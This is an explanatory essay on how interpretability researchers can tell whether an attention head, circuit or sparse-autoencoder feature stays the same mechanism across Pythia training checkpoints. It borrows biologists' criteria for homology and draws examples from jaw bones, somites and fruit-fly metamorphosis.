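# Identifying the same internal mechanism across training checkpoints

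## Checkpoints, circuits and features

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, many thousands of times. Researchers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and some study them to see how the network does a particular thing at each stage. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that a person can understand. Suppose a researcher examines a language model after 4 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and finds a small part that copies a person's name from earlier in the sentence to the output. At 300 billion tokens, she again finds a part that copies names, but in a different place in the model. She then has to determine whether the model kept one mechanism throughout or had two, one after the other.

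If a later checkpoint uses the same mechanism that a researcher has already explained, her explanation still applies. If a new mechanism produces the same answers, she has to start again, and any monitor she attached to the old one may now be measuring something irrelevant. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) points out that most studies of language models' internals examine only the end of pretraining, although the models people use often go through further training.

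### Checkpoints and the Pythia suite

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Tigges and colleagues took theirs from Pythia, a family of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). Biderman's team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

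Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run used about 300 billion. The team saved the weights before training began and then after every 1,000 steps, which gives 144 evenly spaced checkpoints. They also saved ten early checkpoints, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, for a total of 154 per model. The other public model families in the team's comparison had at most 30.

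All the models in a suite trained on the same text in the same order, and a released tool reproduces the contents of each batch. A researcher who notices a change between two checkpoints can therefore read exactly what the model trained on in between.

The spacing between checkpoints limits what a researcher can observe. Tigges and colleagues found that name-copying heads emerge somewhere between 2 and 8 billion training tokens, and Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range, at roughly 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion. If a component started and stopped performing a function between two checkpoints, neither checkpoint would show it.

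### The parts of a transformer

The Pythia models are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position and adds the result of its computation back to it. Layers pass information to one another only through this sum, called the residual stream. A final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

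Each layer holds two kinds of component. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, a head adds the following at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ measure how strongly the head attends from position $i$ to position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from position $j$ and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that attending and copying are separable operations. Two heads can therefore agree in one and differ in the other, so "the same head behaviour" is already ambiguous at the level of individual heads.

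Each attention head has an address consisting of its layer and its index within that layer, both counted from zero. For example, head (4,6) is head 6 of layer 4. Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 144 addresses.

### A task, and the heads that solve it

The best-studied mechanism in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

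The proposed explanation is a three-step procedure: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has come up before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on and steer the last group, the name-mover heads, away from "John". Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to a name and copy it to the output.

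Some other types of head recur in the literature. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises the score of B when A appears again. A successor head raises the score of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". A copy-suppression head lowers the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model was about to predict, which is roughly the reverse of what a name-mover does.

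These labels come from tests whose results vary by degree. Wang and colleagues defined a copy score for name-movers. They passed a name's vector from early in the network through the head's OV matrix and on to the logits, then measured how often the same name was among the top five. The three name-movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. Because the calculation assumes that the head attends perfectly to the name, Wang and colleagues also examined the attention patterns. A head could keep a high copy score from one checkpoint to the next even if its attention shifted to other tokens.

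In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) classify a head as a successor head if it favours the correct next item for more than half of the tokens in eight series of numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) says that the term "induction head" first referred loosely to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, then sets out to define it more precisely.

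### Circuits, ablation and patching

The heads that solve the John and Mary puzzle, with the connections between them, form a circuit. The whole model can be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is enough for most of the model's performance on one task.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it and watching how the model's output changes. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on its usual average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but loses the information about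 which name occurs twice.

Patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. For example, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher saves one head's output and inserts it into a run on the original sentence. If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying information that the answer depends on. Path patching is a narrower version in which the altered output reaches only chosen receivers, such as the name-movers, so the researcher can test one connection at a time.

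The same operations can test the faithfulness of a whole circuit, which is how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone. For Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, $F(C)$ came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Tigges and colleagues needed circuits for many checkpoints and could not trace each by hand, so they used a program to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the performance.

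One set of weights can yield two different faithful circuits. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name-movers, took over the copying. They also assembled a simpler circuit without those backups, and its faithfulness score was within 0.1 of the full model, closer than that of the circuit with them. So if the circuits found at the 4-billion-token and 300-billion-token checkpoints contain different heads, part of the difference may come from the search and not from the model.

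Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same parts are knocked out of both. Their circuit scored well under random knockouts, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Completeness also takes a lot of computation to check, and Tigges and colleagues say few people use it.

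### Features and sparse autoencoders

Heads are coarse units, and a researcher may want to find something finer, such as where the model registers that a word is a French surname. A single neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP layer, often can't be matched to one such property, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If each property of the input is rarely present, a network can give each one its own direction and represent far more properties than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. They demonstrated this in small artificial networks and said it was unclear how far the result extends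 to real ones.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than individual coordinates, and they call what they find features. The word has no agreed definition, and Elhage and colleagues considered three without committing to any. In practice, a feature is a pattern that a particular tool isolates in the activations (the vectors a model computes on a given input). It has a set of inputs that activate it and a direction that it writes.

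The tool is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the general form that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out, leaving aside an optional function on the output, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $z$ is a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The function $f$ may be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest. The output $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds when it is active, and the length of that column is its decoder norm. Training in the original style minimises

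$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha \|z\|_1$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes using many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied this method to two Pythia models. They used a single matrix for the encoder and decoder, so the same direction detects a feature and writes it. With separate matrices, a feature can have two different directions, and one might compare either across checkpoints.

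One of their features responds mostly to apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the score for "s", as in "let's", fell the most. The dictionary had at least two other apostrophe features, one for words like "we'll" and one for words like "don't". Someone who matched features by a short description of what activates them could easily confuse the three.

### What has an address and what has none

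Training updates each weight step by step, so within a single run the weights of head (4,6) at 300 billion tokens derive directly from the weights of head (4,6) at 4 billion. The head's index is meaningful only because of this history. The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so swapping heads 6 and 7 with all their weights would not change what the model computes. Head (4,6) in one model therefore has no particular connection to head (4,6) in another model that started from different random weights.

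A head's role can change during training even though its weights evolve continuously. Tigges and colleagues found that head (4,6) in Pythia-160m becomes a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stops being one at about 30 billion.

Dictionary features don't even have an index that identifies them across checkpoints. An SAE is a separate network trained afterwards on a checkpoint's activations, so feature 556 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 556 in the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling an SAE's features, encoder and decoder together, leaves its function unchanged.

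Sorting can fix differences in feature order, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats order and sign as trivial differences and examines whether independent trainings agree on everything else. They often do not. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same fully trained Pythia-160m, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. By their criterion, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

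Feature stability depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features are stable across random starts when the SAE may use 64 features at a time, about 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. More reassuringly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information the model uses, and that the unstable ones together reflect a recurring structure that each SAE divides up differently.

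All of these comparisons hold the model fixed. If one SAE is trained on the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and another on the checkpoint at 300 billion, each will have features with no counterpart in the other. Some of these unmatched features would appear even if the model had not changed. One response is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several checkpoints at once.

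## How biologists decide that two structures are the same

Whichever tool a researcher uses, she needs a standard for deciding when two findings are the same mechanism. Biologists have argued for about two centuries over a similar standard for body structures, because they cannot compare animals without one. An anatomist has to decide that a flipper is a forelimb before she can describe how the forelimb changed between land mammals and whales.

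### Owen's definitions and Darwin's explanation

In 1843 the English anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and ...". He defined an analogue as a part in one animal with the same function as a part in another. A whale's flipper and a human arm are homologues, although one steers and the other grasps. A bird's wing and a butterfly's wing are analogues. Two organs can also be both, like the wings of a swallow and an albatross.

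Owen explained homologues by an ideal plan that all vertebrates followed. After Charles Darwin published his theory of evolution in 1859, biologists came to explain them by descent, so that two organs are the same if both derive from one organ in a common ancestor. Fitch (2000) gives a modern version that covers genes and behaviour as well as organs. Homologous characters descend, usually with some divergence, from one ancestral character, while analogous characters resemble each other but have converged from unrelated ancestral characters. This definition of analogy is narrower than Owen's, because a pair of characters can no longer be both homologous and analogous.

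Nobody can observe the common ancestor of whales and humans and trace how its forelimb changed in each lineage. Biologists infer descent from indirect evidence, so every judgement of homology is a hypothesis that new evidence may overturn, as the philosopher James DiFrisco and the biologist Johannes Jaeger stress. Many authors have proposed criteria for making this inference, and *Homology of process* (DiFrisco and Jaeger, 2021) is among the latest papers to do so.

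### Remane's criteria and Patterson's tests

The German zoologist Adolf Remane published three criteria for deciding that two structures are the same in 1952. The oldest is position. *On the hodological criterion for homology* recounts that the French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire was identifying parts by their connections to other parts some 30 years before Owen's definition. In a whale's flipper and a human arm, a single bone at the shoulder leads to a pair of bones and then to the wrist. The bones differ greatly in size and shape but come in the same order.

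Remane's criterion of special quality concerns structural detail that an organ's function does not explain. Animals under similar pressures may evolve similar organs separately, so a similarity that their function requires is poor evidence of common descent. A bird's flight feather has a central shaft with rows of barbs on either side, and palaeontologists have found feathers with the same structure on *Caudipteryx*, a dinosaur that could not fly. Insulation does not require such an elaborate structure. The more complex the shared detail, the less likely it is to have evolved twice.

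Remane also counted organs that share neither position nor detail as homologous if a series of intermediate forms connects them and each form matches its neighbours by the other criteria. DiFrisco and Jaeger's examples include the parietal eye, a light-sensitive organ on top of the head in some reptiles, and the mammalian pineal gland, which lies deep in the brain and secretes a hormone.

In 1982 the British palaeontologist Colin Patterson described tests that a proposed homology could fail. The first test is similarity. A bat's wing has bones and a butterfly's has none, so the proposal that they are the same organ fails this test.

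Patterson's conjunction test rules out a homology between two structures if both occur in the same animal. A giant panda grips bamboo with what looks like a thumb, but it also has the usual five digits, the innermost of which corresponds to the human thumb. The gripping "thumb" is therefore not homologous to the human thumb; it is an enlarged wrist bone. The test needs an exception for repeated parts, such as the vertebrae of one backbone. Owen called the relation between such parts serial homology.

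Patterson gave the most weight to the congruence test, which compares a proposed homology with the family tree that other evidence supports. For example, birds and mammals are both warm-blooded. If they had inherited this trait from a common ancestor not shared with cold-blooded animals, they would be each other's closest relatives. But skeletons and DNA indicate that birds are more closely related to crocodiles than to mammals, so biologists conclude that warm blood evolved separately in birds and mammals.

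### Four cases that pull the criteria apart

In most textbook examples, position, structure, origin and function all lead to the same conclusion, so it hardly matters which one a biologist uses. Cases where they lead to different conclusions are more useful here, because during training, part of a network can also remain the same by one criterion but not by another.

A lizard's lower jaw hinges on its skull where two bones meet, the articular and the quadrate. In mammals, the same two bones are the hammer and anvil of the middle ear, which carry sound from the eardrum. Fossils record some of the steps in this change. *Morganucodon*, an early relative of mammals, had the old hinge and a new one side by side. The new hinge, formed by other bones, eventually replaced the old one. A lizard's jaw joint and a mouse's are analogous because they do the same job in nearly the same place but are made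 of different bones.

The lens of a newt's eye develops from the outer layer of the embryo's skin. If an experimenter removes the lens, a new one grows from the edge of the iris. According to *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution*, the embryologist Hans Spemann thought that the concept of homology seemed to break down here, because different material could produce the same part and the same material could produce different parts. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, an Austrian biologist, blamed the difficulty on biologists' assumption that each organ has its own starting material from the beginning. In his view, the stable thing was the organisation of the whole. He also objected that such an operation does not occur in normal development, which is true but does not explain why the new structure counts as a lens.

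The British embryologist Gavin de Beer argued that homologous structures need not come from the same layer of the embryo, form in response to the same signals from neighbouring tissue, or depend on the same genes. *Modularity, homology, heterochrony*, a review of his work, concludes, however, that all three criteria have held up over time. They can still serve as evidence of homology even if none of them defines it.

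Evolution can also replace the developmental basis of a trait without changing the trait. John True and Eric Haag named this developmental system drift in 2001. DiFrisco and Jaeger illustrate it with somites, the blocks of tissue from which vertebrates form their backbone and ribs. In the tail end of the embryo, cells switch certain genes on and off in a regular rhythm, and neighbouring cells signal to one another to synchronise. The rhythm slows and stops as cells leave this region, which marks off one block after another. Fish, birds and mammals all make somites this way.

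The genes vary much more. Clocks in different lineages use different members of one gene family, and the full sets of genes that oscillate overlap surprisingly little. One signalling pathway keeps the cells synchronised in zebrafish, but in mice and chicks the cells need it to start oscillating and to continue. Someone who compared only the genes might conclude that these animals had separate mechanisms.

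The fourth case occurs within one animal's life. A fruit fly larva and the adult it becomes both use a brain structure called the mushroom body to learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. Input and output neurons divide the structure into compartments, ten in the larva and sixteen in the adult. In *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila*, Truman, Price and colleagues (2023) studied what becomes of the larval neurons. They used genetic switches to give chosen neurons a permanent fluorescent label late in larval life, then looked for the labelled cells in the adult.

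Truman and colleagues determined the fates of 28 of the 32 types of neuron that define the compartments of the larval mushroom body. Four types of input neuron died. Many others withdrew their branches and grew new ones within the adult mushroom body, and some left it for other circuits. Two output neurons, MBON-g1 and MBON-g2, joined the central complex, a different part of the brain. The larva and the adult both have vertical lobes in the mushroom body, but no cells link the larval lobe to the adult ones. The paper describes the larval lobe as a "facsimile" that substitutes until the usual cells exist.

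A neuron can keep its position and shape through metamorphosis and still change its function. The input neuron DAN-d1 changes less than any other that Truman and colleagues studied. When experimenters activate it in a larva while presenting an odour, the larva learns to avoid that odour for a short time. Activating another input neuron, DAN-c1, does not have this effect. In the adult, DAN-c1 produces the short-term avoidance, and DAN-d1 takes part in longer-lasting memory. Truman and colleagues attribute the switch to a change in which input neuron works with the output neuron through which the larva learns avoidance. It is DAN-d1 before metamorphosis and DAN-c1 after it.

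The wiring changes almost completely. In the lobes, no pairing of an input neuron with an output neuron survives. Seven output neurons that serve in both stages have 42 possible connections among them. The larva has 7 of these and the adult has 13, but only 3 are present in both. That is 7% of the possible connections, compared with about 5% if the two stages were wired independently. Earlier experiments had suggested that flies remember some of what they learned as larvae, but Truman and colleagues found no simple circuit that could carry the memory over, though they leave open a more complicated route. *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila* reports no sign of the memory itself.

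### Sameness at one level and not at another

Bats and birds inherited their forelimbs from a four-limbed ancestor that had no wings, so their wings are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings. Whether two structures are homologous therefore depends on what they are being compared as. DiFrisco and Jaeger accept only a coarser homology between a bat's wing and a bony fish's front fin, as paired appendages, because the fin lacks the divisions that correspond to upper arm, forearm and hand.

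Brain anatomists sometimes deliberately compare structures at a coarser level. Corresponding regions in the embryos of two species may grow into adult parts that look quite different. In *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*, Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) call this "field homology". They warn that homologous structures need not have similar forms or functions, and that such similarities may even mislead.

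Whether two processes count as the same also depends on the range of species compared. Crickets add most of their body segments one by one at the rear, while fruit flies mark out theirs almost simultaneously. The simultaneous method arose within the insects that undergo complete metamorphosis, so at that scale it is a novelty and not homologous to the cricket's. Across all insects, however, both methods derive from one ancestral process, and DiFrisco and Jaeger treat them as transformed versions of it. Some bugs and beetles are intermediate, forming their front segments together and their rear segments in sequence.

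DiFrisco and Jaeger compare four examples level by level. In one, a process that builds the adult skeleton throughout sea urchins' wider group also came to build a skeleton in sea urchin larvae.

| What is compared | Somites across vertebrates | Segments across insects | Segments in fruit flies and related flies | Urchin larval skeleton and adult skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | same | same | same | different |
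| Developmental process | same | depends on the range of species | same | same |
| Gene network | partly the same | partly the same | same | same |
| Individual genes | partly the same | partly the same | partly the same | same |
| DNA sequence | unknown | different | different | unknown |

No level stays the same in every column, so none can substitute for the others. For the same reason, a claim about a neural network needs a stated level.

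### Character identity and homology of process

If form, function, source and genes can all change, something else must explain why biologists can follow an organ through evolution. The evolutionary biologist Günter Wagner distinguished a character, such as the forelimb, from its states, such as the arm, wing and flipper. He proposed that each character gets its identity from a core network of genes that regulate one another. The signals that activate this network and the genes that shape the final organ may change while the core remains.

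The urchin's skeleton is a problem for this proposal because one gene network builds two different structures. Beetle horns and butterfly wing spots raise a similar problem, since both appear to reuse a process that first built insect limbs. Drift poses the opposite problem, because it changes the genes that produce a character while the character stays the same.

In 2020 Wagner, DiFrisco and the philosopher Alan Love widened the idea from gene networks to what they called character identity mechanisms. They proposed that cell types, tissues and organs each have their own kind of mechanism, which may consist of interacting cells as well as genes. Such a mechanism must hold together as a unit and have a recognisable causal profile, so that biologists can trace it even where its parts and triggers differ. *Reframing research on evolutionary novelty and co-option* argues that this model is more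 precise than the popular concept of "deep homology", which biologists apply when unrelated organs use the same ancient genes.

Critics doubt that every recognisable organ has such a mechanism behind it. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* accepts that some may exist but says there is no reason to assume in advance that features of the body correspond one to one with modules that control their development. An anatomist who sees a distinct organ may expect a distinct mechanism and look for one. *Character individuation* adds that biologists can divide an organism into parts by function, description or development, and that these divisions do not always coincide. Like the anatomist, an interpretability researcher who has named a behaviour may expect to find one circuit responsible for it.

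DiFrisco and Jaeger argue that a developmental process can be homologous independently of its genes and its outcome. They list six kinds of evidence: the same parts, the same outcome, the same position relative to other processes, the same dynamics, the complexity of those dynamics, and transitional forms. None is necessary or sufficient. An earlier account by Scott Gilbert and Jessica Bolker required homologous proteins, which would exclude any process whose proteins had been replaced during evolution.

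To say what "the same dynamics" means, they turn to mathematical models. In general form, such a model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, p)$$

where $x$ lists quantities that change as the process runs, such as protein concentrations, and $p$ lists slower-changing parameters, such as rates of production and decay. From many starting points the system may settle into the same steady state or the same repeating cycle, which mathematicians call an attractor. As $p$ varies, attractors can appear or vanish. DiFrisco and Jaeger count two processes as dynamically the same if their models have the same arrangement of attractors and of the parameter boundaries at which these change. Two models can satisfy this condition with different genes in the equations.

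An old objection to calling processes homologous is that a process is a function, and Owen excluded function from homology. DiFrisco and Jaeger answer that Owen excluded an organ's use, whereas the sequence of changes that makes up a process belongs to the process itself. A harder problem is that similar dynamics can evolve twice, particularly when there are few workable ways to do a job. In one of their own examples, crickets and vertebrates both make segments with a clock that slows and stops, and both processes divide into the same three working parts, yet DiFrisco and Jaeger say the two are not homologous. They argue that independent evolution is less likely when the shared dynamics are complex, but they offer no rule for weighing one criterion against another and doubt that anyone will find one, so specialists have to decide case by case.

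### Applying the criteria to a training run

The vocabulary of homology has already reached machine learning. Kist (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, an opinion article in the journal *F1000Research*, proposes using it to compare network designs. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image-recognition networks built on one plan with different numbers of layers, would be homologues. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which recognise images by different means, would be analogues. Kist suggests a combined score,

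$$S_{\text{total}} = \alpha S_{\text{structural}} + \beta S_{\text{functional}} + \gamma S_{\text{interaction}}$$

in which the structural term compares the layout of the computation, regardless of training, and the functional term compares outputs or internal representations. The third term stands for the interaction between the two, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. One way to measure structure is to line up two networks layer by layer, as geneticists line up DNA, with penalties for gaps and mismatches. Kist notes that this handles branching designs badly.

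The score is of little use for comparing checkpoints from one run, and the separate criteria are more useful. Every checkpoint in a run has the same layout, so the structural term is always at its maximum. Kist shows that one layout can perform different functions, using a tiny network that computes AND, OR or XOR depending only on its weights. The functional term could detect changes during training, but different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. Kist also defines homologues largely by their similarity, although the jaw and ear bones are homologous without being similar. Kist calls the article's analogies "conceptual rather than literal", and both peer reviewers approved the article with reservations.

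Of the biologists' criteria, position is the easiest to apply to checkpoints. Head (4,6) stays at the same layer and head index throughout a run, and Geoffroy's connections correspond to the components that the head reads from and writes to. The architecture alone does not show which of these connections the model uses, so the researcher has to test them, for example by path patching.

The criterion of special quality is more demanding. Suppose name-copying heads at two checkpoints both have high copy scores. Any head that does this job will score highly, so the scores are evidence of a shared job but only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A shared quirk that the task does not require, such as also copying the names of months, would be stronger evidence because coincidence would explain it less well. Training can produce the same solution more than once. Gould and colleagues found successor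 heads in models of many sizes, and models that started from separate random weights have no common ancestor from which to inherit such a head.

A training run provides a far better record of intermediate forms than fossils do. Pythia's saved checkpoints form a dated series, although they don't show the changes that happen between them. Even in a complete series, each checkpoint may closely resemble the next while the first and last have little in common, just as a series of fossils links a jaw hinge to an ear. For a biologist, such a series establishes homology. But an interpretability researcher usually wants to know whether her old explanation still holds, which the series does not by itself show. An account of how a lizard's jaw bones bear the force of a bite does not explain how a mouse hears with the homologous bones.

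The conjunction test also has a counterpart, since two heads active at the same checkpoint are different heads, however alike their behaviour. Patterson's congruence test has no counterpart within a single training run, because it needs several lines of descent so that the distribution of many characters can show which lines split from which. A single run is one line that never splits, and the order of its checkpoints is already known, so there is no tree for a proposed match to contradict. A researcher could create branches by continuing training from one checkpoint in several different ways, but she would then be comparing several runs.

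### Persistence within one individual

A training run without branches is more like the life of one fly than the evolution of flies. Homology relates parts of different organisms through an ancestor, while persistence relates a part to itself at an earlier time. Truman and colleagues established persistence without an evolutionary tree, by labelling a cell in the larva and finding the label in the adult.

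An attention head's address identifies it across checkpoints in the way that the label DAN-d1 identifies a cell in the fly. Finding head (4,6) at two checkpoints doesn't establish that it does the same thing or works with the same components at both. In the fly, a function can also persist while the cell responsible for it changes, as when short-term avoidance learning comes to depend on a different input neuron.

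In *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, Montévil and Mossio (2020) discuss a similar division for whole organisms. One tradition identifies an organism by its history, particularly its line of descent, and another by the relations among its parts and with its surroundings. Montévil and Mossio argue that biologists need both. In a training run, the history of each weight is already known, so nearly all the effort goes into working out the relations.

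Features from separately trained sparse autoencoders have no label to link them, so a researcher has to match them by resemblance. Truman and colleagues had to do the same for two larval neurons they could not label, and matched them to two adult neurons with very similar anatomy. The match is plausible, but the same method would have failed for MBON-g1 and MBON-g2, whose adult forms look nothing like their larval ones.

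## Stating which kind of sameness is claimed

The claim that two checkpoints contain "the same circuit" is incomplete, like the claim that a bat's wing and a bird's wing are the same. A researcher has to say what she is comparing and in what respect, and she should do so before measuring anything. Otherwise she can pick whichever meaning of "same" her results support.

### The unit and the relation

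The unit is what the claim is about. It may be a single head or a set of edges, since two circuits with the same heads can have different edges. A search program usually produces the set of edges, so the claim should name the program and its cut-off. A feature exists only relative to a dictionary, so a claim about a feature has to name the dictionary.

The largest unit is a whole algorithm, such as the three-step procedure for the John and Mary puzzle. An algorithm can be described too loosely to distinguish one mechanism from another. For example, "the model outputs the right name" is true of every model that solves the task, so no finding about a model's internals could contradict it.

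The relation is the respect in which two units are the same. Four relations cover most claims about checkpoints:

- Same component: the unit has the same address.
- Same role: it does the same job in the task, such as copying the right name to the output.
- Same computation: it gets from input to output through the same intermediate steps.
- Same effect on the output: removing it changes the model's answer by the same amount.

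Different kinds of sameness can match an early head to different late heads, as in this invented example. A researcher tests a model on sentences like the one about John and Mary, all with the right name straight after "and". At the early checkpoint, head (5,1) copies whatever name follows "and", and removing it lowers the logit difference by 2. Head (5,8) does nothing useful yet. At the late checkpoint, head (5,1) no longer copies names and instead lowers the score of the repeated name. Head (5,8) now copies the right name, but finds it by attending to the name that has occurred only once. Removing either head at this checkpoint lowers the logit difference by 2. Which late head is the same as the early head (5,1)?

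| Relation | Late counterpart of early head (5,1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same component | (5,1) | It has the same address |
| Same role | (5,8) | It copies the right name |
| Same computation | neither | Neither finds a name by word order |
| Same effect on the output | both | Removing either costs 2 |

All four answers are correct. The researcher could easily get the third one wrong, because the two methods of finding the name always agree on her sentences. To distinguish them, she needs sentences that mention Mary first and John second, so that the name after "and" is the wrong answer.

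Real measurements can also support one claim of sameness but not another. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a chosen variable from a model's activations, on six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes read the variable almost perfectly at every size. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction each probe had learned. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, this changed the model's answers no more than pushes in random directions did. "The model represents this variable throughout training" would therefore be a fair summary of the probe results, but "this direction affects the output throughout training" would be false. Xun also trained new probes for each checkpoint, so their constant accuracy does not show that the direction stayed the same.

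### Trott's five axes of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) asks the related question of what it would mean to find the same circuit in two separately trained models. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", borrowing the idea from neuroscientists, who compare cell types across brains that are never identical.

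Two components correspond on the functional axis if they meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. They correspond on the developmental axis if they emerge at similar points in training, for instance after 2 billion tokens. The positional axis compares their places in the network, either absolutely (layer 3) or relatively (halfway through the layers). The relational axis compares how they interact with other components, for example whether one kind of head always sits in the layer after another kind. The configurational axis compares their geometry, for example whether their weights occupy the same region of weight space.

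Trott tried out two of the axes, the developmental and the positional, on 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. He used Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size he compared nine training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. These runs come from van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who released 45 new Pythia runs so that others could study how much such choices matter. Trott gave each model sentences from ten English stories and scored every head by

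$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

The timing was very similar across runs. Strong 1-back attention appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The position of the heads varied much more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

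Trott notes that he measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, he calls the measure "purely behavioral". His curves also don't track individual heads. Each curve plots the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, so it could stay smooth even if one head stopped attending to the previous token and another started. Trott's result therefore concerns when models acquire 1-back attention and does not establish whether any particular head keeps it.

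The axes work differently when both checkpoints come from one run. Functional and relational tests can still detect differences, because a head's function or the components it interacts with can change during training. A head's position never changes, so it cannot help decide whether the head is the same component, but position does show whether a role has moved to another layer. Timing is not a criterion here, because two checkpoints of one run always come from different times. It still helps establish the order of events, such as whether one head stopped copying before another began.

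The configurational axis is easier to use within a training run than across runs. Equivalent heads in separate runs can have weights that look unrelated, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Within a run, a researcher can compare a head's weights directly with its earlier weights. But training changes weights gradually, so neighbouring checkpoints will be similar whatever the head is doing, and only similarity over a long interval is informative.

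Trott considers shared function the minimal standard for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and probably the only one that is strictly necessary. In Owen's terms, this is a standard for analogy. It suits comparisons between separately trained models, but within one training run it would mean, by definition, that a component could not stay the same if its function changed. Researchers studying a single run need to be able to say that a head is the same component with a new role.

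### Verdicts and what would refute them

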